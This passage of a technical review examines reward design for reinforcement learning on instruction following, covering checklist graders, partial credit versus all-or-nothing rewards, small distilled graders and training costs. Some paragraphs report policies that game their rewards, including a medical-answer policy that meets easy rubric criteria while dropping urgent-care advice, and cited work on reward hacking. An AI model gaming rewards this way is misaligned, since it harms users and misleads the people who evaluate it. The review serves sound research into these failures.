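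A weighted average can also combine a script's result and a judge's score on the same constraint. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a large judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 of these scores to reduce noise. If a program can also check the item, the method averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score. An answer that the program correctly fails can therefore still get 45 if the judge gives it 90. VerIF avoids this by using only scripts to check hard constraints.

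### One group of answers and one wrong verdict

Suppose the bonsai instruction has only a word limit, a professional tone and the metaphor, which gives one script check and two soft verdicts. The policy writes four answers, and TinyJudge's formula scores them. The last two columns show what happens if the grader wrongly accepts the metaphor in answer B, which mentions bonsai once but never uses it to explain anything.

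| Answer | Word limit | Tone | Metaphor | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | Met | 2 | +1.18 | 2 | +0.90 |
| B | Met | Met | Broken | 1.5 | +0.51 | 2 | +0.90 |
| C | Met | Broken | Broken | 1 | −0.17 | 1 | −0.30 |
| D | Broken | Broken | Broken | 0 | −1.52 | 0 | −1.51 |

With correct verdicts, the mean reward is 1.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.74. Training reinforces A more than twice as strongly as B. It still reinforces B, because B is better than the group's average even without the metaphor.

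After the error, A and B have the same advantage. The policy still learns to keep to the limit and sound professional, but training now rewards a passing mention of bonsai as much as a real metaphor. B's undeserved reward also raises the average, so A gets less reinforcement than it should, and C gets a heavier penalty even though the grader judged it correctly.

A wrong rejection does similar damage within a single group. If the grader had missed the metaphor in A instead, A and B would both have a reward of 1.5 and an advantage of 0.82. Over many groups, however, wrong acceptances may be worse. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier work that found wrong acceptances are often more harmful in reinforcement learning. This may be because training makes wrongly accepted answers more common, so the grader has more chances to repeat the mistake,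 while wrongly rejected answers become rarer.

The same error has a different effect under other formulas. This table shows only answer B's advantage. The weighted average uses equal weights and verdicts of exactly 0 or 1.

| Reward | Correct verdicts | Metaphor wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TinyJudge | +0.51 | +0.90 |
| Weighted average | +0.45 | +0.96 |
| VerIF | 0 | +0.90 |
| All or nothing | −0.58 | +1.00 |

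An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the answer meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Of the four rewards, it is the only one that discourages B when the verdicts are right. It is also the most sensitive to the error, which turns the penalty for B into strong reinforcement.

### Separate verdicts or one overall verdict

All of this assumes that separate verdicts are better than having the grader read the whole instruction and decide once whether the answer complies. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, analyses when separate verdicts give a better training signal.

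They take strict success as the ideal reward, which is 1 if the answer meets all *K* items on a checklist and 0 otherwise. They compare two imperfect substitutes, a single overall verdict and the average of *K* separate verdicts. For each, they calculate the mean squared error between the resulting policy update and the update from the ideal reward. Apart from a factor that is the same for both substitutes, this error equals the expected squared difference between the substitute reward and the ideal one. That difference is the sum of variance (random error) and squared bias (consistent error).

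Averaging reduces the variance. A yes-or-no verdict that comes out "yes" with probability *μ* has a variance of *μ*(1 − *μ*), which is at most 1/4. If the errors on different items are independent, the average of *K* verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4*K*), or 0.05 for five items.

Partial credit adds bias, however, because an answer that breaks one item should get 0 under the strict standard and gets most of the reward instead. Let *p*′ be the share of satisfied items that the grader passes (its true positive rate) and *q*′ the share of violated items that it fails (its true negative rate). If a failing answer satisfies a share *Δ* of the items, its expected reward is

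$$(1 - q') + (p' + q' - 1)\,\Delta$$

With *p* and *q* as the corresponding rates for the overall verdict, Theorem 1 in *Soft-SVeRL* gives two sufficient conditions for separate verdicts to have an error no larger than the overall verdict's. For an answer that meets every item, it is enough that *p*′ ≥ *p*. For an answer that breaks at least one, it is enough that

$$\left[(1 - q') + (p' + q' - 1)\,\Delta\right]^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

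The right-hand side is the overall verdict's expected squared error on a failing answer. The verdict is 1 instead of 0 with probability 1 − *q*, and the squared error is then 1.

Suppose there are five items, the grader correctly judges 90% of satisfied items and 90% of violated ones, and an overall verdict catches 70% of failing answers. The left-hand side must then be at most 0.3.

| Items broken | Expected reward | Left-hand side | Condition holds |
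|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.060 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.118 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.226 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.386 | No |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.598 | No |

Separate verdicts are better for poor answers and worse for near misses. In the last two rows, the squared bias alone (0.336 and 0.548) exceeds 0.3, so separate verdicts are actually worse there, rather than just lacking a guarantee. Dash and colleagues prove that a longer checklist can't help in such cases, because it reduces only the variance. This looks like a problem for an improving policy, because more of its failures will be near misses.

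The theorem is stricter than GRPO requires. Even a perfect grader would violate its condition on an answer that breaks one item in five, because partial credit gives that answer 0.8 while strict success gives it 0, a squared error of 0.64. All of that error comes from choosing strict success as the ideal. The theorem also counts it as error when a grader adds the same amount to every reward or shrinks all the differences in proportion, although GRPO's standardisation largely removes both effects. It therefore explains the trade-off well but doesn't reliably predict which reward will train the better policy.

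### When errors are correlated

The 1/(4*K*) bound depends on independent errors, which Dash and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. Their general formula for the variance adds a term for every pair of verdicts that tend to be wrong together. If every verdict has variance *v* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, it becomes

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{v}{K}\left[1 + (K - 1)\rho\right]$$

When *ρ* = 0, the variance is *v*/*K*, as before. When *ρ* = 1, it is *v*, so five verdicts are no better than one. When *ρ* is between 0 and 1, the variance never falls below *ρv*, however long the checklist is.

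In the example with four of five items broken, a correlation of 0.5 raises the worst-case variance from 0.05 to 0.15. The left-hand side is then 0.218, and the condition still holds. At a correlation of 1 it is 0.318, and the condition fails. With three items broken, the guarantee already disappears at a correlation of 0.5.

Errors on different items are likely to be somewhat correlated in practice, because one model reads the same answer for every item. A fluent, confident answer may wrongly pass on tone, structure and metaphor together. Separate specialists might make more independent errors, but TinyJudge's three all learned from Gemini 3.0 Pro and may share its systematic errors.

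### How much graders and checklists matter

Dash and colleagues tested their approach on constraints that scripts can check, which gave them the correct verdicts, but they withheld the scripts from training. The policy was Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with some extra training on mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each instruction in advance. Either the 20- or the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model then judged each item in a separate call, and the reward was the share of items the response passed.

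After 500 steps, the policy's IFEval score had risen from 73.9 to 84.2 with the 20B grader and 85.0 with the 120B grader. A policy trained with the actual scripts reached 88.9. Model-based grading therefore produced most of the improvement that the scripts did, but its policies scored about four points lower on constraints that code could have checked exactly.

To separate the effect of the grader from that of the checklist, they varied both and measured IFEval after 200 steps. Training with scripts gave a score of 87.2.

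| Source of the checklist | Untrained policy as grader | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The data set's own constraints | – | 85.9 | 86.6 |

When the untrained policy graded with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the score after training was no better than before. This suggests that a 7B model not trained for grading may not provide a usable reward, even when it judges one item at a time.

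The checklist mattered as much as the grader. The 20B grader with the true constraints did better than the 120B grader with checklists from DeepSeek-R1. A generated checklist can leave out a constraint, combine two in one question or add a requirement the user never made, such as an engaging style. The grader may then answer every question correctly and still reward the wrong thing. VerInstruct has less of this problem because its constraints were written first and then added to the instructions.

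Dash and colleagues also trained policies with a single overall verdict. With the 20B grader, policies trained on separate verdicts scored 84.2 on IFEval, compared with 80.8 for those trained on the overall verdict. With the 120B grader, the scores were 85.0 and 85.6. IFEval has 541 instructions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 3.4-point difference with the 20B grader is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, and the 0.6-point difference with the 120B grader is negligible.

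The graders' measured error rates help explain the pattern. When the 20B model gave overall verdicts, it passed 47.7% of compliant answers and 33.8% of non-compliant ones, a gap of 14 points. When it judged single constraints, it passed 87.3% of those satisfied and 28.3% of those violated, a gap of 59 points. The 120B model's overall verdicts were better, with a gap of 26 points, so it had less to gain from judging constraints separately. These rates may understate how useful the overall verdicts are, because the scripts check only form. A model can also reject an answer for its content, such as listing *1984* as science fiction, and the comparison counts this as an error.

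The theorem explains less of the result than Dash and colleagues imply. They report that their sufficient condition on bias, which ignores variance, held for 81.5% of answers with either grader. But at the measured rates, a failing answer meets that condition only if it satisfies less than about 10% of its constraints with the 20B grader, or less than 1% with the 120B grader. Since each instruction has only a few constraints, such an answer must satisfy none of them. The 81.5% must therefore consist almost entirely of answers that satisfied all or none of their constraints, which would explain why the figure is the same for both graders. The condition doesn't cover partly compliant answers, which are the only ones that partial credit affects.

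### Partial credit or all or nothing

The main argument for partial credit is that the policy can still learn when none of its answers meets every constraint. Suppose a policy meets every constraint in 5% of its answers and writes eight answers per instruction. Under an all-or-nothing reward with correct verdicts, all eight get 0 in about 66% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. Partial credit can still rank the answers within them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the same point by noting that three yes-or-no criteria with suitably different weights allow eight distinct rewards, whereas a single verdict allows two.

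The best direct comparison nevertheless favours the all-or-nothing reward. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, with three versions of the reward. The model scored 58.1 with the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 with the share of criteria satisfied, and 55.7 with a mixture of the two. Their benchmark counts an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion, so it measures what the all-or-nothing reward trains. That standard is reasonable when every constraint is compulsory, but it gives no credit for partial improvements. A large model is also more likely to write some fully compliant answers from the start, so an all-or-nothing reward is less likely to leave it without a training signal.

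The grader's accuracy matters here too, and He and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on human verdicts. Suppose a grader is right about 90% of items, its errors are independent, and an instruction has six constraints. A fully compliant answer passes all six checks only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and an answer that breaks one constraint passes 6% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward therefore rarely goes to an answer that breaks one constraint, but almost half of the compliant answers get nothing. If the grader is right 98% of the time, 89% of compliant answers get the reward. With partial credit and the 90% grader, compliant answers would average 0.90 and answers that break one constraint would average 0.77. This difference is smaller than under the all-or-nothing reward, but much less noisy.

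Partial credit can do harm when one criterion matters more than the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to answer medical questions from a weighted sum of criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that the training hadn't used, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to get emergency care. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

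Summing the criterion scores gives the same credit for an easy criterion as for a difficult one of equal weight, so a policy can make up for a missing decision by meeting more easy criteria. Tests on the untrained model's answers support this. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

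The remedy in that experiment was to group related criteria and give credit only if the answer met every criterion in a group. If the policy satisfies criterion *i* with probability *pᵢ*, independently of the others, the expected credit for a group of weight 1 is the product of these probabilities. The gain per unit of improvement in one probability is the product of the other probabilities. For example, if the policy satisfies three criteria with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, improving the difficult one raises expected credit by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per unit of probability, and improving an easy one raises it by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Under an equally weighted sum, the gain would be 0.33 for each.

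Grouping the original medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. In writing and dialogue, however, two judges who saw no criteria preferred the policy trained on a weighted sum to the untrained one, so the loss doesn't occur in every domain.

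VerIF already groups criteria this way, though by how they are checked. Its soft constraints all share one verdict, so an answer can't use a professional tone to make up for a missing metaphor, as it could under TinyJudge's formula. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues compared formulas with the same grader, so it's unknown how much either system's performance depends on the formula.

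Several newer rewards give partial credit but limit what it can offset:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum but sets it to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.
- *ScopeIF* (2026) gives credit for how nearly an answer meets a constraint, so that 155 words can score better than 300 against a limit of 150. It combines this credit with the yes-or-no verdicts in such a way that meeting another constraint in full always earns more than several near misses.
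- In one version of their method, Dash and colleagues give 1 for full compliance and a fixed fraction of the share satisfied for anything less. If that fraction is a half, an answer that meets four items out of five gets 0.4 instead of 0.8.
- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the scores for criteria that depend on one another. If a rubric asks for a metaphor and also asks that the metaphor be consistent, an answer without one shouldn't get credit for consistency.

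## What training with small graders achieved and what it cost

Three studies trained the same starting model with a small grader and with a larger one. TinyJudge produced a clearly better policy than large judges did. IF-Verifier-7B produced a somewhat worse policy than its teacher did, and the rubric probe produced one about as good as an 8B grader did. All the small graders needed far less computation, but the time this saved varied widely.

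### TinyJudge

Zeng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, using scripts to grade hard constraints and either the 0.6B specialists or a large judge to grade soft ones. The scripts-only rows come from separate runs on hard constraints only.

| Policy | Grader of soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF | IFBench | CFBench | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before training | 72.5 | 51.1 | 28.9 | 44 | 61.4 | 51.6 |
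| | None (scripts alone) | 80.8 | 58.9 | 31.6 | 49 | 69.0 | 57.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 57.2 | 29.6 | 48 | 68.6 | 56.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 78.2 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 48 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 79.5 | 57.1 | 31.0 | 49 | 69.7 | 57.3 |
| | TinyJudge | 82.8 | 64.9 | 35.0 | 54 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| 32B | Before training | 81.7 | 64.5 | 33.7 | 57 | 73.1 | 62.0 |
| | None (scripts alone) | 84.1 | 68.6 | 35.7 | 60 | 75.1 | 64.7 |
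| | Qwen2.5-32B | 83.6 | 68.2 | 33.7 | 58 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 84.5 | 68.3 | 35.7 | 60 | 74.4 | 64.6 |
| | TinyJudge | 86.5 | 73.6 | 41.8 | 64 | 77.0 | 68.6 |

TinyJudge raised the 7B policy's average from 51.56 to 61.52, compared with 57.25 for Qwen3-32B, and had the best score on every test at both sizes. Multi-IF has 4,501 questions, so the 7.8-point lead over Qwen3-32B on that test is too large to be due to the choice of questions, but the 1.1-point lead on FollowBench could easily be. The table gives only one score for each setting, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary between repeat runs.

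Replacing Qwen3-32B with TinyJudge as the grader of soft constraints raised the 7B policy's scores by an average of 5.1 points on the three tests that contain only hard constraints, and 3.1 points on the two that include soft ones. The larger gain on hard constraints is unexpected, because scripts graded those in both runs. Noise in the soft-constraint grades could explain part of it, since a wrong verdict on tone changes an answer's advantage and so disturbs what the policy learns about word limits. But the policy trained with scripts alone had no such noise, and the one trained with TinyJudge still scored 3.8 points higher on the same three tests. Either learning soft constraints helps a policy with hard ones, or the runs differed in some other way.

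Zeng and colleagues held several things fixed. The large judges in this comparison graded the same three families of soft constraint as the specialists, alongside hard constraints. But Zeng and colleagues don't say whether the large judges graded one constraint at a time, as the specialists did. This matters because Qwen3-32B caught far more violations in their human-labelled test when it judged constraints one at a time. If the large judges graded constraints in batches, some of TinyJudge's advantage comes from separate verdicts, which any judge could give. They also don't say whether the large judges' verdicts went into the same reward formula as the specialists'. A run with Qwen3-32B judging each constraint separately, under TinyJudge's formula, would settle both points.

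There is also a reason to doubt that the specialists' higher precision explains the result. With 4B specialists in place of the 0.6B ones, precision was six points higher, but the policy's CFBench score rose only from 54 to 55 and its IFEval score slipped from 82.8 to 82.6. Specialists built on the older Qwen2.5-0.5B produced a policy with 83.4 on IFEval and 52 on CFBench. The step from Qwen3-32B to the 0.6B specialists was about as large in precision, yet it came with five points on CFBench and three on IFEval. (A single shared grader for the three families did slightly worse than specialists of the same size.)

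Other changes to training can help as much as a better grader. *Precision over Diversity* reached an average of 62.7 with a large judge just by removing the instructions on which the policy had never succeeded. *TinyJudge* has no run that combines this filter with the specialists. For hard constraints alone, Zeng and colleagues quote a much better published result. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a policy from the same model family using only scripts, and it scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on their own IFBench, compared with 82.8 and 35.0 for TinyJudge.

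Training on constraints could make a policy worse at other tasks, so Zeng and colleagues also tested general ability with GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and WritingBench (open-ended writing).

| Policy | GSM8K | MMLU | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 92.10 | 74.54 | 5.995 |
| 7B with TinyJudge | 91.88 | 73.20 | 5.972 |
| 32B before training | 95.44 | 78.02 | 6.116 |
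| 32B with TinyJudge | 95.60 | 80.23 | 6.392 |

They conclude that training does no harm, which is fair for the 32B policy because it improved on all three tests. The 7B policy got slightly worse on all three, and its loss of 1.3 points on MMLU is probably real, because that test has about 14,000 questions. These losses are still small compared with its ten-point gain in instruction-following.

### IF-Verifier-7B

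Peng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 SFT with each of three graders for the soft constraints: QwQ-32B, IF-Verifier-7B, and the 7B reasoning model they started from when they trained IF-Verifier-7B on QwQ-32B's critiques. Scripts graded the hard constraints each time. SysBench, which the other studies don't use, tests whether a model follows its system prompt.

| Grader of soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench (preprint) |
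|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 62.0 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70 |
| The same 7B model before distillation | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72 |

Peng and colleagues call the results with IF-Verifier-7B comparable to those with QwQ-32B. This is true on FollowBench and nearly true on Multi-IF, but on IFEval and SysBench the small grader produced only about three quarters of the improvement that QwQ-32B did. The IFEval scores are also slightly inflated for all three graders, because the team used IFEval to choose which version of each policy to keep.

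Distillation helped. On every test except CFBench, the policy trained with IF-Verifier-7B beat the one trained with the undistilled model by 2.9 to 6.8 points. On CFBench, the policies trained with the undistilled model and QwQ-32B tied, and the one trained with IF-Verifier-7B came last, but a two-point difference on 1,000 instructions is within sampling error. A more serious discrepancy is that training with the undistilled model added nine points on CFBench but none on FollowBench, though these are the two tests that include soft constraints.

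The policy trained with the undistilled 7B model as its grader scored marginally higher on IFEval, Multi-IF and CFBench than the one trained with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a judge ten times the size. The 7B model reasons before giving a verdict and the 72B model doesn't, which seems to matter more than size when one verdict has to cover all the soft constraints.

### The rubric probe

Xie and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of the three comparisons, changing only the grader between runs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, on 1,600 science questions, sampling four answers to each. After 800 steps, each trained model answered 100 held-out questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers against the rubrics.

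| Grader | Policy's rubric score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B model with written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

Every grader more than doubled the policy's score. Xie and colleagues also conclude that the 1.7B probe trained a better policy than the 8B model's written verdicts, but the evidence for that is weak. The two intervals mostly overlap, and the difference of 0.049 is about one standard error if the scores are treated as independent. All the policies answered the same 100 questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't include one. Each grader had only one training run, so the intervals also leave out variation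 between runs.

The choice of evaluator also favours the probe. GPT-4o supplied the probe's training labels and then scored the final answers, so the probe steered its policy towards GPT-4o's standards. The 8B model was not trained on those labels and had to answer without reasoning first.

The experiment supports the claim that a 1.7B probe can replace an 8B grader of this kind without visible loss. It also shows that a grader's accuracy only loosely predicts how good the trained policy will be. On fixed answers, the 1.7B probe was far more accurate than the 8B model's written verdicts, yet the policies trained with them performed similarly. The 8B probe was the most accurate grader but produced the worst policy, apparently because it gave almost every answer the top score.

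Xie and colleagues checked the improvement with a blind human comparison. A member of the team saw 100 pairs of answers in random order, one from the untrained model and one from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe. The reviewer preferred the trained policy in 72 pairs and the untrained model in 6, called 13 ties, and was unsure about 9. GPT-4o preferred the trained policy in 80 of the same pairs, and it agreed with the reviewer in 69 of the 72 pairs where both had a preference. This is good evidence that the policy improved in ways a person can see, but it doesn't show that the probe is a better grader than the 8B model, because nobody ran a blind comparison of the policies trained with each.

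Neither policy scored higher on every question. On a question about azeotropes (liquid mixtures that boil without changing composition), the policy trained with the probe gave a wrong mathematical condition and scored 0.167, while the policy trained with the 8B grader scored 0.792. On a question about chemical potential, the policy trained with the probe scored 0.833, while the policy trained with the 8B grader missed most of the criteria.

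There is a little evidence that training improved more than rubric scores. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, averaged over four orderings of the options. The set is small, and the comparison is again only with the untrained model.

### Reasoning, size and training time

Zeng and colleagues timed the first 100 steps of training with each grader and measured how long it took to score an answer.

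| Grader | Training time (hours) | Time per answer (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts alone | 6.9 | 32 |
| TinyJudge, 4B | 7.5 | 59 |
| TinyJudge, 0.6B | 8.1 | 69 |
| TinyJudge, 1.7B | 8.6 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.8 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 302 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.4 | 360 |
| QwQ-32B | 25.8 | 412 |

The final policies come from step 400. At the same pace, a full run would take about 32 hours with the 0.6B specialists and 94 hours with Qwen3-32B. The runs used 64 Ascend 910B processors, so the totals are roughly 2,100 and 6,000 processor-hours.

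The times don't follow model size, so the specialists' small size alone doesn't explain the saving. Qwen2.5-32B has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but took little more than half as long. The 4B specialists were slightly faster than the 0.6B ones, which suggests that fixed overheads matter more than size in that range.

Reasoning explains the times much better. QwQ-32B writes out its reasoning before every verdict, and Qwen3 models do so by default. Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning off for the specialists and mention no such change for the large judges. Qwen2.5-32B has no reasoning mode. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size, saves 11.6 hours, and switching from Qwen2.5-32B to the 0.6B specialists saves another 3.7. This suggests that about three quarters of TinyJudge's time saving comes from not generating reasoning, but the estimate is rough because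 the two 32B models differ in other ways too.

Dropping the reasoning seems to reduce accuracy, since Qwen2.5-32B, which answers without it, was the most lenient judge in the human-labelled test. Distillation may therefore be most useful for getting accurate verdicts from a model that answers immediately. But the policies trained with the two 32B judges had almost the same average, 57.0 and 57.3, so Qwen2.5-32B is the fairer baseline for training time. TinyJudge shortens training by about 31% compared with Qwen2.5-32B, while Zeng and colleagues report a threefold speedup over Qwen3-32B.

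Even that comparison may overstate TinyJudge's speed advantage. The times for the large judges are the same as in the team's pilot experiment, where they graded all seven families of soft constraint, while TinyJudge grades only three.

IF-Verifier-7B takes 120 seconds on one GPU to grade a batch that takes QwQ-32B 180 seconds on eight, a twelvefold reduction in GPU-seconds. It still reasons before grading, so the reduction doesn't come from skipping that step. The model has less than a quarter of QwQ-32B's parameters, which explains only part of the difference. Shorter critiques might explain the rest, but Peng and colleagues don't report their length.

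Training speeds up by much less than twelve times. Grading with QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds, or 80% of each step, so a full step lasted about 225 seconds, with 45 spent on everything else. With IF-Verifier-7B on a single GPU, a step would take about 165 seconds, or 27% less. If a team instead kept all eight GPUs for grading and the work divided perfectly, grading would take 15 seconds and a step about 60. Peng and colleagues put their entire training at about 1,900 GPU-hours, so either saving would be worthwhile.

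The probe reduced grading time much more than it reduced the length of the run, and this difference was larger than for any other grader. By step 800, the 8B model had used 24.98 hours of judging time and the probe 2.33, a ratio of 10.7. The 8B model took 1.28 seconds to score a single criterion, while the probe, which generates no text, took 0.08. The whole run took 11 hours 12 minutes with the 8B model and 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe, a reduction of 21%.

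The 24.98 hours of judging time is a sum over individual calls, many of which ran at once, so it is more than twice as long as the run itself and only part of it can have delayed training. The policy also had to write its answers, a reference model had to score them, and the optimiser had to update the parameters. If calls overlapped to the same degree in both runs and this other work took equally long, the 8B model delayed training by about 2.6 hours and the probe by about a quarter of an hour, while the other work took about 8.6 hours in each run.

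The time a smaller grader can save therefore depends mostly on what share of the run was previously spent on grading. The shares in this table are estimates from the published times.

| Change of grader | Share of time spent grading before | Reduction in grading work | Fall in elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B to 0.6B specialists | 71% | 5 times (time per answer) | 65% |
| QwQ-32B to IF-Verifier-7B | 80% | 12 times (GPU-seconds) | 27%, with one GPU instead of eight |
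| 8B written verdicts to 1.7B probe | 23% | 11 times (judging time) | 21% |

### Graders in published training reports

Two 2026 reports from teams that release whole models describe the graders they used for instruction-following, and none of those graders was a small distilled model.

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe an open model from the chip maker AMD with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. To train it to follow instructions, they used only scripts as graders and gave credit for the share of constraints satisfied. They say they chose deterministic checks over a learned reward model to avoid reward hacking on long reasoning traces. This choice limits the training to hard constraints, meaning those a script can check.

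IFEval rose from 77.1 to 84.1 over 1,400 steps, but the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 73.2 to 65.2. Liu and colleagues recovered the loss by restarting from the earlier model and adding a stage of distillation, with the instruction-following version as teacher for instructions and the earlier model as teacher for everything else. The final scores were 83.7 on IFEval and 73.4 on AIME 2025. Training with an exact grader can evidently still harm a policy's other skills. This is also a reason to be cautious about TinyJudge's clean result on GSM8K, whose school-level problems might not reveal such a loss.

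Grading with scripts doesn't rule out reward hacking either. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) attributes a drop in answer quality to a reward that checks the constraints but not how well the answer serves the underlying request.

In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's team used a large judge to help grade 13,000 conversations and graded 14,000 single requests with scripts alone. Scores rose from 90.5 to 94.5 on IFEval, from 63.8 to 77.8 on Pyatkin's IFBench, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. AIME 2025 fell by only 1.2 points. The team saw no serious reward hacking at this stage and suggests that the model had little opportunity to exploit the judge, because following instructions is close to what it already did. The team has no run without the judge, so the judge's contribution to these gains is unknown.

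Some research on training methods uses distilled graders. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) uses an 8B grader distilled from Qwen3-32B to train an 8B policy. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains a 4B grader on a teacher's judgements, including the programs the teacher ran to check an answer, then uses that grader to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers still pay for a commercial model. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), GPT-5-mini grades each criterion separately while a 4B policy trains on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria.

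The policies in these papers have 4 to 8 billion parameters, so a 32B judge can easily take more compute to run than the policy. Rufus-Air has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Generating answers with a model of that size and updating it probably takes up a larger share of each training step, so a small grader would save proportionally less time.

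## Generalisation from one constraint family to another

TinyJudge has graders for only three of the seven soft constraint families. This is enough if a policy that learns to follow those three also improves at the other four. A separate question is whether a grader can judge a family outside its training data, for example whether a style grader could check the bonsai metaphor. Either kind of generalisation can occur without the other. A policy rewarded only for its tone might learn to attend more closely to every part of an instruction, even if its grader couldn't judge metaphors. It is also possible that a grader judges every constraint well but the policy improves only on the constraints it was rewarded for following.

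### Policies trained on a single family

Zeng and colleagues chose their three families after a pilot experiment. They split VerInstruct's soft constraints into seven families, trained a policy on each with GRPO, and tested the seven policies on CFBench. They also trained an eighth policy on all the families together.

| Training data | Constraints | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 44 |
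| Structure | 16,456 | 50 |
| Style | 15,343 | 50 |
| Semantic | 34,782 | 49 |
| Language | 17,185 | 47 |
| Layout | 24,868 | 46 |
| Spatial | 17,340 | 46 |
| Linguistic | 36,162 | 45 |
| All seven families | About 162,000 | 47 |

They conclude that structure, style and semantic constraints generalise better than the rest, and suggest that these three are more foundational. In their limitations section, they add that the reasons need further investigation.

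Style and structure score highest despite having the fewest constraints, and the linguistic family scores lowest despite having the most, so the amount of data doesn't explain the ranking.

Chance could explain a good part of the gaps between families. The difference between two independent scores on CFBench's 1,000 instructions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so even the largest gap, five points, is only a little over two standard errors. Picking the best families after seeing the results also exaggerates their lead. If all seven were equally useful, the top three would still beat the other four by about 2.3 points on average, whereas the actual gap is 3.7 points. This is weak evidence of a real difference. The paper reports only one training run per family, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. It also doesn't compare the policies instruction by instruction, which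 would be more sensitive because they all answered the same instructions.

The overall CFBench score is also a flawed measure of transfer. CFBench includes style constraints, and an answer succeeds only if it meets every requirement, so a policy trained on style could gain several points by correcting the tone of answers that already met the other requirements, without getting better at anything else. Training on a family would appear to generalise well if that family's constraints were common in CFBench and the starting model often broke them. Measuring transfer requires a score for each training family on each test family, but Zeng and colleagues report only the overall score.

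Training on hard constraints alone does about as well by this measure as training on the three chosen families. In the same team's earlier comparison, the policy trained this way scored 49, using only scripts as graders rather than a model.

The family counts add up to about seven times the number of instructions in VerInstruct, so most instructions must contain constraints from several families. Zeng and colleagues also don't say whether, when they trained a policy on one family, they deleted the other families' constraints or left them in without rewarding them. If they left them in, the style policy was repeatedly asked for a certain layout and got no reward for complying, which could have taught it to ignore such requests.

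### How the judge may have affected the ranking

A large judge supplied the rewards in these runs. It was probably Qwen3-32B, since the run on all seven families has the same score as the earlier soft-only run with that judge. If the judge graded some families more accurately than others, training on those families would have produced better policies even if the skills transferred equally well.

This fits the result at the bottom of the table. The linguistic family includes limits on sentence length and forbidden words, and Peng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was weak at grading counting and keyword constraints. The linguistic policy's score of 45 may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to a lack of transfer.

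It fits the top of the table less well. Judges were among their least accurate on style in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, yet the style policy tied for first place. There are several possible reasons:

- The two studies define style differently, so the judge may have faced easier requirements in VerInstruct.
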